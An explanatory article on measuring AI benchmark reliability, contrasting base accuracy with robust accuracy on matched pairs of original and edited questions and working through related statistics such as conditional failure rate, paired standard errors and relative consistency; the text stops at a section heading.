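# Base accuracy and robust accuracy: why isolated benchmark questions can overstate the reliability of AI systems

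## What a benchmark score measures, and what a matched pair adds

Base accuracy is the share of test questions that an artificial intelligence system answers correctly when each question stands alone. Robust accuracy is the share for which the system answers both the original question and a slightly edited version correctly. Robust accuracy can therefore never be higher than base accuracy, and in published experiments the gap between them ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole base score. The gap is harder to interpret, because it can come from brittle reasoning, chance, an edited question that happens to be harder, or a mistake in the edit.

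A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks (its items), each with a reference answer and a rule for deciding whether a response matches it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which scores a response 1 if its final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of items that score 1, so a model that solves 900 of 1,000 problems has an accuracy of 90%. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching at least in part.

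People who read the score usually want to know how the model will do on problems beyond those 1,000, and a sampling argument lets them estimate this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a draw from a larger, unseen population. If the draw is fair, 90% on the sample is an estimate of the success rate in the population, and its margin of error shrinks as the number of questions grows. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing benchmark results, also treats a score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. On this reading, accuracy is a forecast of reliability, so a model that was right nine times in ten on the test should be right about nine times in ten afterwards.

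A benchmark's questions may not fairly represent the skill being tested. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers. Even with a perfectly representative sample, each question is marked only right or wrong, and a right answer does not show how the model reached it.

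### One right answer, several ways of reaching it

A benchmark might include this question: "Maya has 12 eggs. Each cake takes 4 eggs. Can she bake 3 cakes?" The correct answer is yes. One model might divide 12 by 4, get 3, and answer yes, while another answers yes to everything. Both would score 100% on a benchmark of 100 such questions if Maya always had enough eggs.

If Maya has 11 eggs instead of 12, the correct answer changes from yes to no. The model that divides gets this right, and the model that always answers yes gets it wrong. A hundred more questions like the original would have reduced the margin of error but would not have distinguished the two models.

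Recall is a third way to answer correctly. If the training text contained Maya's question and its answer, a model could reproduce the answer without doing any division, and it too would probably still answer yes with 11 eggs. Bean and colleagues observe that memorised items undermine the score because, for many abilities, the process matters as much as the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who test models on everyday practical advice in *The Model Says Walk*, call a correct answer to an unpaired question of this sort "ambiguous evidence".

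Balancing the benchmark, with as many questions answered no as yes, would bring the always-yes model down to 50%, but a model could still use the wording of a question to guess the answer. Research on visual question answering, a task in which a system answers questions about a picture, shows how. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, noted that always answering yes got 68% of the yes/no questions in a leading dataset right. A neural network given the question but not the picture got more than 78%. These scores were possible because people had written the questions while looking at the picture, and few people ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that for questions beginning "Do you see a", answering yes without looking at the picture scored 87%. For some other openings, no was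 the more common answer, so a system could have exploited these patterns even if the dataset had contained equal totals of yes and no.

Both groups therefore balanced each question separately. Zhang and colleagues asked workers to alter a clip-art scene as little as possible so that the answer to the same question flipped. Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find a similar photograph with a different answer. A system that ignores the picture must then be wrong about at least one picture in each pair.

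A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a question can still be right about one of them, so adding edited versions to a benchmark is not the same as scoring in pairs. When Goyal and colleagues scored the balanced photographs one at a time, their question-only network still got 41%, against 48% on the original dataset. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports a clearer contrast for the clip-art scenes, where guessing the usual answer succeeds about half the time on single scenes and never on complete pairs.

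*Lost with a Map* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Its tests use twins, which are pairs of items with different currently valid values, and a model gets credit for a twin only if it gives the right value for both items. Qwen-7B-IT, a small model, was right on 43.4% of single items but only 2.7% of twins. If every item belongs to exactly one twin, the model got one item right and the other wrong in about 81% of twins, which is roughly what would happen if it habitually named the same value both times. The format does not itself force low twin scores, since Llama-70B-IT, a much larger model, got both items right in 72.1% of twins.

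### Edits that change the answer, and edits that should not

Removing an egg is an answer-changing edit because it changes the correct answer. If Maya's 12 eggs instead become 12 brown eggs, the edit is answer-preserving, since colour doesn't affect the number of cakes. The four ways of answering below all get the original question right but differ in which edited versions they get right.

| Way of answering | 12 eggs (correct: yes) | 11 eggs (correct: no) | 12 brown eggs (correct: yes) |
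|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the eggs by four | yes | no | yes |
| Always answers yes | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| Repeats a stored answer to the original | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| Switches its answer after any edit | yes | no | no (wrong) |

Any model that never changes its answer, including the one that always answers yes, would pass a test made only of answer-preserving edits. If the test had only answer-changing edits, a model that switches its answer whenever the wording looks unfamiliar would pass, but only the model that does the division would pass both tests.

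The table also has two identical rows, because a model that always answers yes and a model that repeats a stored answer get the same results on the questions about Maya's eggs. To distinguish them, a tester needs an original question whose correct answer is no, which the always-yes model would get wrong and the model with the stored answer would get right.

The term "answer-preserving" is sometimes used more loosely to include edits that keep the method but change the result. If each cake takes 4 eggs, 12 eggs make 3 cakes and 20 eggs make 5, and both answers come from the same division. A model that gives the same answer to both questions gets at least one wrong, so the argument that a model can pass by repeating its answer applies only to edits that leave the correct answer unchanged.

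An edit meant to change the correct answer can also fail to change it. Goyal and colleagues collected fresh answers for every photograph their workers had picked, and for about 9% of the questions the most common new answer was the same as the old one. If a benchmark keeps the intended answer as its reference in such a case, it marks a correct response as a failure.

### The identifiability audit of August 2026

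In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the argument about Maya's eggs in a form they could check by enumeration, without running any model. They ask whether the property a test is supposed to measure is identifiable, meaning that the observations the test collects could, in principle, determine it.

Luo and colleagues define seven "policies", which are fixed rules that assign a response to every input and serve as simplified versions of a model's behavior. The ideal policy answers the original question correctly, updates its answer correctly when an edit changes the correct one, and otherwise keeps its answer. One flawed policy always repeats its original answer, another changes its answer after any edit, and a third always returns the same letter. A fourth updates correctly only under some assignments of the letters A, B and C to the possible answers. The behavior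 of the other two depends on whether the experimenters use the letter the model writes out or compare the probabilities it assigns to each letter.

When tested on the base question alone, all seven policies give the same correct response, so the audit puts the ideal policy in the same class as the six flawed ones. The underlying theorem is that a test can identify a property if and only if every policy with the property differs from every policy without it on something the test observes. If a policy with the property matches one without it on everything observed, any score computed from the observations is the same for both and must be wrong about one of them, and adding more items of the same kind does not help.

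With an answer-changing question in the test, three flawed policies remain indistinguishable from the ideal one. Adding an answer-preserving question leaves two, also reading the answer off in both ways leaves one, and also trying all six assignments of letters leaves none. The full test takes 36 observations per problem, but Luo and colleagues searched for the smallest set that rules out all the flawed policies and found that two observations were enough. Each of the 26 such pairs combines an answer-changing question with an answer-preserving one.

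The result holds for the seven policies Luo and colleagues chose, but a longer list might require more observations. A real model may also mix policies. The audit included one mixture, which combined the ideal policy with the one that keeps its original answer. The full set of observations distinguished this mixture from the seven pure policies but was not enough to determine its exact proportions.

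Luo and colleagues then tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on short logic problems. Each problem gave some facts and rules, and a statement to label true, false or unknown. A separate solver program determined the correct label for the original and for both edited versions. In a pilot with 24 problems, asked in several formats, the models answered the original correctly in 232 of 576 cases. In those 232 cases, they kept their answer after the answer-preserving edit 92% of the time, and switched to the new correct label after the answer-changing edit 17% of the time. They did both in 32 cases, or 14%. A test with only answer-preserving edits would have made the same models look very consistent.

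Nearly a third of the pilot cases contained an invalid response, mostly because Llama did not give a usable answer letter. When the researchers restricted the output to valid labels, a gap between base and robust accuracy remained for each model. On a larger set of 48 problems, balanced across every possible change of label, base accuracy was 62.0%, and the models answered all three versions correctly 32.4% of the time.

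These figures describe two small models on artificial problems. The two kinds of edit also differed in form, since the answer-changing edits replaced a supporting fact while the answer-preserving ones added an unrelated fact. This may explain some of the difference between 92% and 17%.

### Four scores from one table

A matched pair is an original question together with a version that differs from it by one controlled edit. Suppose that a model answers 100 such pairs, with these results:

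| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Four scores follow from the table.

- Base accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answers correctly: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Variant accuracy is the share of edited questions that it answers correctly, scored by themselves: 75 of 100, or 75%.
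- Robust accuracy is the share of pairs in which it answers both versions correctly: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- The conditional failure rate is the share of edited versions that it gets wrong among the pairs whose original it got right: 20 of 90, or 22%.

The usual benchmark report would give only the 90% base accuracy. Adding variant accuracy would show a fall of 15 points, but that understates the loss, because the model failed the edited versions of 20 questions it had originally answered correctly. The five pairs in which it got only the edited version right offset part of this loss in the average but add nothing to robust accuracy. Estimating how many of the 20 failures would occur by chance alone requires a separate calculation.

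Gains on some questions can completely hide losses on others in an average score. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) redrew charts from three existing question sets with new data, so that the same question usually had a new answer. On CharXiv, a set of scientific figures, nine proprietary models averaged 59.2% on the originals and 61.6% on the redrawn charts. But when the models had answered the original correctly, they got only 72.6% of the redrawn versions right, a conditional failure rate of about 27%. The average still rose because gains on charts the models had first missed outweighed these losses.

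The wrong answers give only modest support for attributing those losses to memory. The model repeated its old answer in about 6% of the redrawn versions, as a model relying on recall would, and gave a different wrong answer in about 21%. Chance also explains some of the losses. On ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three sets for these models when Jiang and colleagues changed the data, five GPT models failed on the altered version 321 times after solving the original chart. When the researchers reran everything twice, 67% of those failures recurred both times.

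Papers use different names for the same quantities. Jiang and colleagues report "conditional variant accuracy", and *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) reports "pairwise consistency". Both are one minus the conditional failure rate, so both would be 78% in the table of 100 pairs. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses "contrast consistency" for the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, which is robust accuracy for sets of any size. The 32.4% for Luo and colleagues' logic problems is robust accuracy over sets of three. Some papers use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy on the edited questions alone, which here would be 75% instead of 70%.

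In research on image classifiers, "robust accuracy" has another meaning. An attacker changes the pixels of a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, and searches for a change that makes one particular classifier mislabel it. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under this attack. The correct label stays the same, whereas the missing egg changed the correct answer, and the edit is the most damaging one that the search can find within a set limit. Researchers who write matched pairs usually fix their edits in advance and give every model the same ones. Gardner and colleagues, who deliberately kept models out of the editing, call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their own sets. A classifier with 50% robust accuracy under attack has therefore withstood a search for its weaknesses on half the pictures, which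 is a different test from handling half of a set of matched pairs, where each pair has a single edit that wasn't aimed at the model.

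## How pairs are scored, and how much of the gap is arithmetic

In the table of 100 pairs, the model answered 90 originals correctly, then got the edited version wrong for 20 of them, which left 70 complete pairs. The same step works for any table of this kind:

robust accuracy = base accuracy × (1 − conditional failure rate)

Here that is 0.90 × (1 − 0.222) = 0.70. The second factor is at most 1, so robust accuracy cannot exceed base accuracy. The two are equal only if the model gets the edited version right every time it gets the original right. Almost any model that makes mistakes will therefore show a gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove anything about how the model reasons.

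Variant accuracy already accounts for much of the gap between base and robust accuracy. The model answered 90% of the originals and 75% of the edited questions correctly, so across 100 pairs it got 10 originals and 25 edited questions wrong. If no pair contained two wrong answers, those 35 errors would affect 35 pairs and leave 65 fully correct. If all 10 wrong originals were paired with wrong edited versions, the errors would affect only 25 pairs and leave 75 fully correct. Robust accuracy therefore had to fall between 65% and 75%. In general, its upper limit is the smaller of the two accuracies, and its lower limit is their sum minus 100%, or zero if that is negative.

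Within those limits, a natural reference point is the independence baseline, the robust accuracy expected if errors on the two versions were unrelated. It is base accuracy times variant accuracy, here 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5%, slightly below the model's 70%. Of the questions the model answered correctly in their original form, it fails 22% once they are edited. This conditional failure rate is slightly below the 25% expected under independence, which is the model's failure rate on all edited questions.

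The 20-point gap in these numbers has three parts. If the model had done as well on the edited questions as on the originals, with unrelated errors, its robust accuracy would have been 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, 9 points below base accuracy. The lower variant accuracy lowers this by another 13.5 points, and the tendency of right answers to fall in the same pair raises it by 2.5. Only the 13.5 points come from the edited questions being harder for this model, and we can't tell from this calculation whether that is because the model reasons badly or because the questions would be harder for anyone.

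### Correlation and flip rate

The correlation of correctness within pairs puts the distance from the independence baseline on a standard scale. For right-or-wrong scores it is called the phi coefficient:

correlation = (robust accuracy − B × V) / √(B(1 − B) × V(1 − V))

where B is base accuracy and V is variant accuracy. The table gives 0.025 / 0.130, or about 0.19. Zero means that errors are unrelated, and a positive value means that the model tends to get both versions right or both wrong. In the table it was right on 78% of edited versions when it had the original right and on 50% when it had the original wrong. The correlation could not have reached 1 here, because the model made more errors on edited questions than on originals. The upper limit of 75% complete pairs corresponds to a correlation of only 0.58.

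A strongly negative correlation is a warning sign that the model repeats its answer after an edit that should change it. In *Lost with a Map*, the small model Qwen-7B-IT answered 43.4% of single items correctly but got both halves right in only 2.7% of twins. If it was equally accurate on each half, the correlation is about −0.66.

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how often they answer both questions in a pair correctly. Paranjape and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model with and without 90,000 automatically generated counterfactual questions. On AmbigQA, a set of closely related questions, both versions had an accuracy of 46.81%. But when the model answered one question of a pair correctly, its accuracy on the other was 51.7% without the extra training and 55.9% with it.

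The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model is right on one version and wrong on the other, here 20 + 5 = 25%. Average accuracy falls by only 15 points because gains offset some of the losses. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on software for making small edits to test questions, gives an example from a set of science exam questions. One edit replaced words with others that people easily confuse with them. Average accuracy stayed almost the same for every model tested, but about fifty of each model's answers changed.

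Some papers define the flip rate by changes in the model's answer rather than changes in whether it is correct. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) counts every case in which the model's answer differs between the two versions, including a change from one wrong answer to another. When an edit changes the correct answer, a model that gets both versions right has flipped under this definition but not under one based on correctness.

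### Guessing

Suppose every pair consists of two yes/no questions with opposite correct answers. Someone who flips a coin for each question gets 50% of single questions right and, since both flips must come out right, 25% of pairs. Someone who always answers yes also gets 50% of single questions right but none of the pairs. *MME* (2023), a benchmark for models that take pictures as well as text, has two questions for each image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. It reports the percentage of single questions answered correctly and the percentage of images for which both answers are right. Random guessing gives 50% and 25%, respectively.

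A pair score of 25% does not show that a model is guessing. A model that knew the answers for a quarter of the pairs and said yes to everything else would also get both answers right in 25% of pairs, but it would get 62.5% of single questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader needs both scores to distinguish this model from one that guesses.

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied pair scoring to Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. The paired sentence ends in "small", so "it" refers to the suitcase. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained on similar sentences, resolved 89.7% of the single sentences, but it resolved both sentences in only 79.4% of the pairs.

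If both scores cover the same sentences, the pair score is at its lower limit, since 89.7% + 89.7% − 100% = 79.4%. In that case, the model never got both sentences in a pair wrong. The two sentences offer the same two candidates but have opposite correct answers, so when the model got only one right, it chose the same candidate both times. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, changing the word did not change the model's answer.

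Pair scoring does not remove every shortcut, because a model can still get a pair right by relying on a clue that reveals the answers to both sentences. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model only the part of each sentence that contained the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", which should make it impossible to tell what the pronoun refers to. On the Winograd schemas, the model still got 64.9% of these fragments and 33.9% of the pairs right, compared with 50% and 25% for random guessing. On Winogrande, a larger collection written by crowd workers, it got 53.1% of the fragments and 22.3% of the pairs right.

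### Larger sets of versions

Many tests have more than two versions of each question and give credit only if the model gets all of them right. Elazar and colleagues generalize this rule to any kind of score by giving each group of versions the lowest score in the group. They argue that success on every version is better evidence of understanding, that one failure makes the other successes suspicious, and that guessing works less often.

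Robust accuracy falls quickly as the number of versions in each set grows. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of five versions would answer every version correctly in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the sets if its errors were independent. With ten versions, that would fall to about 60%. The model's accuracy on single questions is the same in both cases, so a robust accuracy of 60% on sets of ten may describe the same model as 90% on pairs. If the errors clustered in the same sets, the five-version score could rise as high as 95%, and if they were spread across as many sets as possible, it would fall to 75%.

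On Luo and colleagues' logic problems, base accuracy was 62.0% and robust accuracy over sets of three was 32.4%. If the chance of a correct answer were 62% on every version and errors were independent, the expected robust accuracy would be 0.62³, or about 24%. Part of the gap between 62.0% and 32.4% therefore comes from requiring three correct answers instead of one.

The score expected from guessing also depends on the set. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark of 327 ambiguous questions in 86 groups, calculates it by multiplying the chances of guessing each question in a group correctly, then averaging over the groups. Guessing would get every question right in a group of two four-option questions and one three-option question about 2% of the time (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3). Using one guessing rate for all groups would be wrong when they differ in size or in the number of options.

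### Failures without any edit

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. If a tester asks each question twice with identical wording, the model will get both answers right 81% of the time. Among the questions it got right the first time, it will fail 10% the second time. If the tester labeled the second copy an "edited version", the conditional failure rate would be 10% even though nothing had been edited.

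Another model with the same base accuracy might always be right on 90 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 10. If each question were asked twice, it would get both answers right in 90% of pairs and have a conditional failure rate of zero. A single run cannot distinguish the two models, so the tester also runs a no-edit control, asking the original question again unchanged and measuring how often the result differs.

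Most models presumably lie between these extremes. If a model has chance x of answering a question correctly, its chance of answering correctly twice is x², so the loss from asking twice is x − x², or x(1 − x). This loss is largest when x is 50% and zero when x is 0% or 100%. Its average over all questions is the gap between base and robust accuracy that a no-edit control should show. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this average prediction variance, meaning the variation from generating different answers to a fixed question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works out a case in which the questions' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average 1/6. Base accuracy would then be 50%, while robust accuracy without any edit and the conditional failure rate would both be 33%.

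The calculation assumes that a model's second answer is independent of its first. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested a similar assumption by asking models the same questions in repeated passes. On borderline questions, the number of right answers per pass varied about as much as would be expected from independent answers (0.61 to 1.09 times the predicted variance). A more sensitive check rejected independence in three runs whose answers shared a random seed or a prompt, so a no-edit control should use a new seed for each answer.

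*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, a setting in most models that controls how random their answers are, because doing so changes what the test measures. At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most likely next word. In one of the paper's examples, every question that the model would get right more than half the time then becomes a certain success, and every other question a certain failure. A question at 51% looks as secure as one at 99%, though a trivial edit may be enough to change the result. A no-edit control would find few changes or none, while the edited questions would still show the effect of borderline answers.

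Even a proper no-edit control cannot show whether a model is responding to the specific edit or would respond to any change of wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

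The same paper compares the two controls. Two Llama models answered three yes/no questions about what should happen next for each of 100 patients, before and after four kinds of edit to the text: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain phrases and adding colourful language. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers differed more than repeated sampling of the unchanged text would explain. Only 2 of those 14 differences also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase matched for length. Yang and colleagues warn that the choice of control may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2, because the two tests use different statistics. They add that a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which makes its effect harder to exceed.

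Matching the length of the edits matters because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues had one model answer paraphrases that altered between 5% and 60% of the text, the share of answers that changed on one of the questions rose from 6% to 14%. Anyone comparing a long edit with a one-word paraphrase would therefore attribute an effect of the edit's length to its content.

A control this strict might hide real effects, so they also asked the Llama models whether the patient was male, before and after swapping the gender. The answers changed in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the paraphrase control.

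When an edit changes the correct answer, the edited questions and paraphrases should be compared by failure rate, because a correct model should change its answer after the edit but keep it after a paraphrase. If the table's model got the original right but then failed 10% of questions repeated unchanged and 12% of paraphrases, about 10 of its 22 points would be left to attribute to the edit itself. Some of those 10 points could still come from the edited questions being harder.

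### The error of a paired difference

Base accuracy fell by 15 points in the table, but one hundred pairs is a small sample, and a different hundred would have given a different figure. We can estimate how much the figure would vary by scoring each pair 1 if the model got only the original right, −1 if it got only the edited version right, and 0 otherwise. The table has twenty pairs at 1, five at −1 and seventy-five at 0, so the average score is 0.15. The variance is the flip rate minus the square of the average score, 0.25 − 0.0225 = 0.2275. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 4.8 points.

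*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it applies equally to one model on two versions of each question. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured fall, here from about 6 to 24 points. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be slight or severe. If the same 25 flips had been split 15 to 10, the fall would have been 5 points with a standard error of about 5, too small to distinguish from no change. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions as the table, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

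Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would give an error of 5.3 points instead of 4.8. Pairing reduces the error only slightly here because the correlation within pairs is low. A correlation near zero would make the two errors almost equal, and a negative one would make the paired error larger.

Asking each version several times can help more. Wang finds that when two language models answer the same questions, variation in their answers to each question typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if two models with an accuracy of about 50% answer each problem once, their scores must differ by around 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant. If many answers are averaged for each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging should help in the same way when one model answers an original and an edited question,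 although Wang measured differences between models. Repeated answers also make it easier to identify which edits cause failures. If a model answers a question correctly ten times out of ten before an edit and never afterwards, that is much stronger evidence that the edit caused the failure than one wrong answer in a single attempt.

Pairs made from the same original question are not independent, because a model that gets the original wrong may fail all five of its rewordings for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* measured the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems each translated into several languages. Treating the translations as independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping each problem with its translations gave 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a method for detecting small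 changes in a model's behavior, accounts for this by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects the correction to mixed-effects models, which estimate the difficulty that questions in a group share.

### Relative consistency

More accurate models complete more pairs almost automatically, so it is hard to tell which of two models is more consistent. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) propose comparing each model with imaginary models of the same accuracy. They hold the number of right answers fixed and ask how many pairs would be complete if those answers were scattered over the questions at random.

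With n pairs there are 2n questions. Suppose that a model gets a of them right and completes c pairs. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the number of arrangements with exactly a right answers and c complete pairs is

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The first factor counts the ways to choose the c complete pairs, which contain 2c right answers. The second counts the ways to put each of the other a − 2c right answers in a different remaining pair, so that no more pairs are complete. The third counts the ways to choose which question in each of those pairs was answered correctly. Dividing by C(2n, a), the number of all arrangements with a right answers, gives the probability of c complete pairs.

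The smallest useful example has two pairs of questions, with two of the four questions answered correctly. The two right answers can be arranged in C(4, 2) = 6 ways. They fall in the same pair in two of these arrangements and in different pairs in the other four. If all six are equally likely, the model completes one pair with probability 1/3 and none with probability 2/3.

Relative consistency is the probability that a random arrangement completes as many pairs as the model did or fewer. A high value means that few equally accurate models would complete more. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite probability, that an equally accurate model would do better, but its formula and results use the definition given here.)

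Johnson and Marasović illustrate this with two invented models tested on 100 pairs. The first gets 65% of the questions right and completes 45 pairs, while the second gets 75% right and completes 55. They say the second, which is better on both counts, is the one to choose for practical use. But its relative consistency is 37.1%, against 93.0% for the first. If correct answers were scattered at random, the first model would complete about 42 pairs and the second about 56, so the first is about three pairs above expectation and the second about one below. If the models came from different training methods, this could suggest that the first model's method does more to make answers consistent.

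A difference of a few pairs can change relative consistency a lot. The model in the table of 100 pairs has 165 right answers and 70 complete pairs, while scattering the right answers at random would give 68. Those two extra pairs give it a relative consistency of about 95%, although its correlation within pairs is only 0.19. Relative consistency ranks a model among equally accurate models but shows little about how far apart they are.

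The Winograd score discussed above was at its lower limit, with every error in a different pair. The percentages match 28 errors among 136 pairs. If those errors were placed at random, the counting formula gives about a 21% chance that they would all fall in different pairs. The model did choose the same candidate in both sentences of those 28 pairs, but with so few errors this doesn't show a general tendency to do so.

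Johnson and Marasović then reanalysed four results that Gardner and colleagues had published in 2020 with their contrast sets. In the table below, accuracy is averaged over original and edited questions. The fourth column is the square of that average, which is roughly the pair score we would expect if errors were scattered at random.

| Task | Accuracy | Complete pairs | Expected from accuracy alone | Relative consistency |
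|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical parsing (UD) | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.6% | about 0% |
| Reading about cause and effect (ROPES) | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 97.8% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 95.2% |
| Judging whether a claim has support (PERSPECTRUM) | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 97.6% |

The parser and the ROPES model completed almost the same share of pairs, but given its accuracy, the parser should have completed nearly twice as many. The 8.0% on MC-TACO is low, but slightly higher than expected from an accuracy of 26.0%. In three of the four cases, the models' ordinary error rates explain the low or falling pair scores, and only the parser's score needs a further explanation. The reanalysis is approximate because Johnson and Marasović had only the accuracy on the full original test and assumed that it was similar on the part that Gardner and colleagues had edited.

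They also compare two kinds of question pairs about passages that contain a negation. The model UnifiedQA-v2 had almost the same accuracy on pairs made by paraphrasing the negation (66.3%) and on pairs made by changing what it applied to (66.8%). But it answered both questions correctly in 58.2% of the paraphrase pairs and only 42.9% of the others, with relative consistencies of 100% and 17%. A model that tends to overlook edits would produce this pattern.

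The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard, and Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that real ones are not. Suppose a model is certain to solve half of the originals and their edited versions, and has a 30% chance of solving each of the other questions. Its accuracy is 65%, so the formula predicts about 42% complete pairs, but the model would complete about 54%. Its relative consistency on a few hundred pairs would be close to 100% just because the edited versions of easy questions are also easy. A positive correlation within pairs can likewise come from shared difficulty as easily as from a method that carries over from one version to the other. Unequal difficulty between the two versions instead lowers the expected number of complete pairs.

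Shared difficulty raises relative consistency, so a high value is weaker evidence than a low one. Shared difficulty therefore can't easily explain the parser's near-zero result.

### Frequency of use

Users can see wrong answers less than 30% of the time even when robust accuracy is 70%, because a user normally asks one version of a question and needs one right answer. Suppose that 2% of real queries resemble the edited questions in the table and 98% resemble the originals. Expected accuracy is then 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 75% = 89.7%. It would be 87% if a fifth of the queries resembled the edited questions, and 75%, the lowest any mixture can give, if all of them did.

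The sampling argument in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* leads to the same conclusion, because it assumes the questions are a representative sample. Testers who build matched pairs include one edited question for every original, regardless of how often such questions come up in everyday use. Forecasting everyday accuracy therefore requires a separate estimate of that frequency.

Frequency is the wrong weight when some errors do much more harm than others. In 1,000 queries with the 2% mixture, the model would make about 98 errors on ordinary questions and 5 on the unusual ones. If an error on an unusual question does a hundred times as much harm as one on an ordinary question, those 5 errors account for about 84% of the total harm. For example, a hospital might want a system to recommend a drug for most patients but withhold it from the few with a certain allergy. A system that recommended it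 to everyone would lose little average accuracy. If the hospital wants to hand over only the decisions that the system gets right both with and without the allergy, robust accuracy is the share it can hand over.

The pair score also matters when an adversary can choose which version to ask. Someone trying to get a wrong answer from the model in the table could succeed on 30 of the 100 pairs: the 20 where the model gets only the edited version wrong, the 5 where it gets only the original wrong, and the 5 where it gets both wrong. The model answers both versions correctly in the other 70 pairs, so its robust accuracy is 70%. This assumes that the adversary knows which version the model will get wrong and that the model's answers do not vary. If they do vary, the adversary can keep asking, and a model with a 90% chance of being right each time would answer all five of five attempts correctly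 only 59% of the time.

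## Expert-edited language tests, from 2020 to 2026

In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the second sentence follows from the first, but they often appear in contradictions. This pattern comes from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences, and a model can use it to rule out an answer without comparing the two sentences. The usual test does not expose this shortcut because the test examples have the same pattern as the training examples.

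Gardner and colleagues give this case as one of their reasons for making contrast sets. They describe similar patterns in DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on facts in a paragraph. The most common answer to its "how many" questions is 2, and when a question asks about the order of events, the events usually happened in the order the paragraph mentions them.

Collecting more questions in the same way would reproduce the same patterns. Gardner and colleagues instead made small edits to existing test questions, usually changing the correct answer. A contrast set consists of an original question and one or more edited versions. Because most of the wording stays the same, a model that relies on a pattern in the wording will tend to repeat its original answer.

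The editors were researchers who knew each test well and in most cases had created it. Gardner and colleagues recommend such experts over crowd workers, who may not know which phenomena a test is meant to cover. The researchers edited ten tests: five of reading comprehension, and one each on film reviews, the order of events in news stories, grammar, debating positions and pairs of photographs. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took about a working week. Grammar edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the required change.

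The film reviews came from an earlier project in which Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of Internet Movie Database (IMDb) reviews with as few changes as possible. Gardner and colleagues wrote their own reversals of the same reviews to compare expert edits with crowd edits. In one original review, the director's ambition comes to very little and the film never connects with its audience. In the edited version, the effort pays off and the film connects deeply, so the correct label changes from negative to positive even though much of the wording is the same.

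A grammar edit can be even smaller. In "Clerics demand talks with local commanders," the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks, while in "Clerics demand talks with great urgency," it describes the demanding. A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, should link the phrase to the noun "talks" in the first sentence and to the verb "demand" in the second.

### Scores on originals, edits and whole sets

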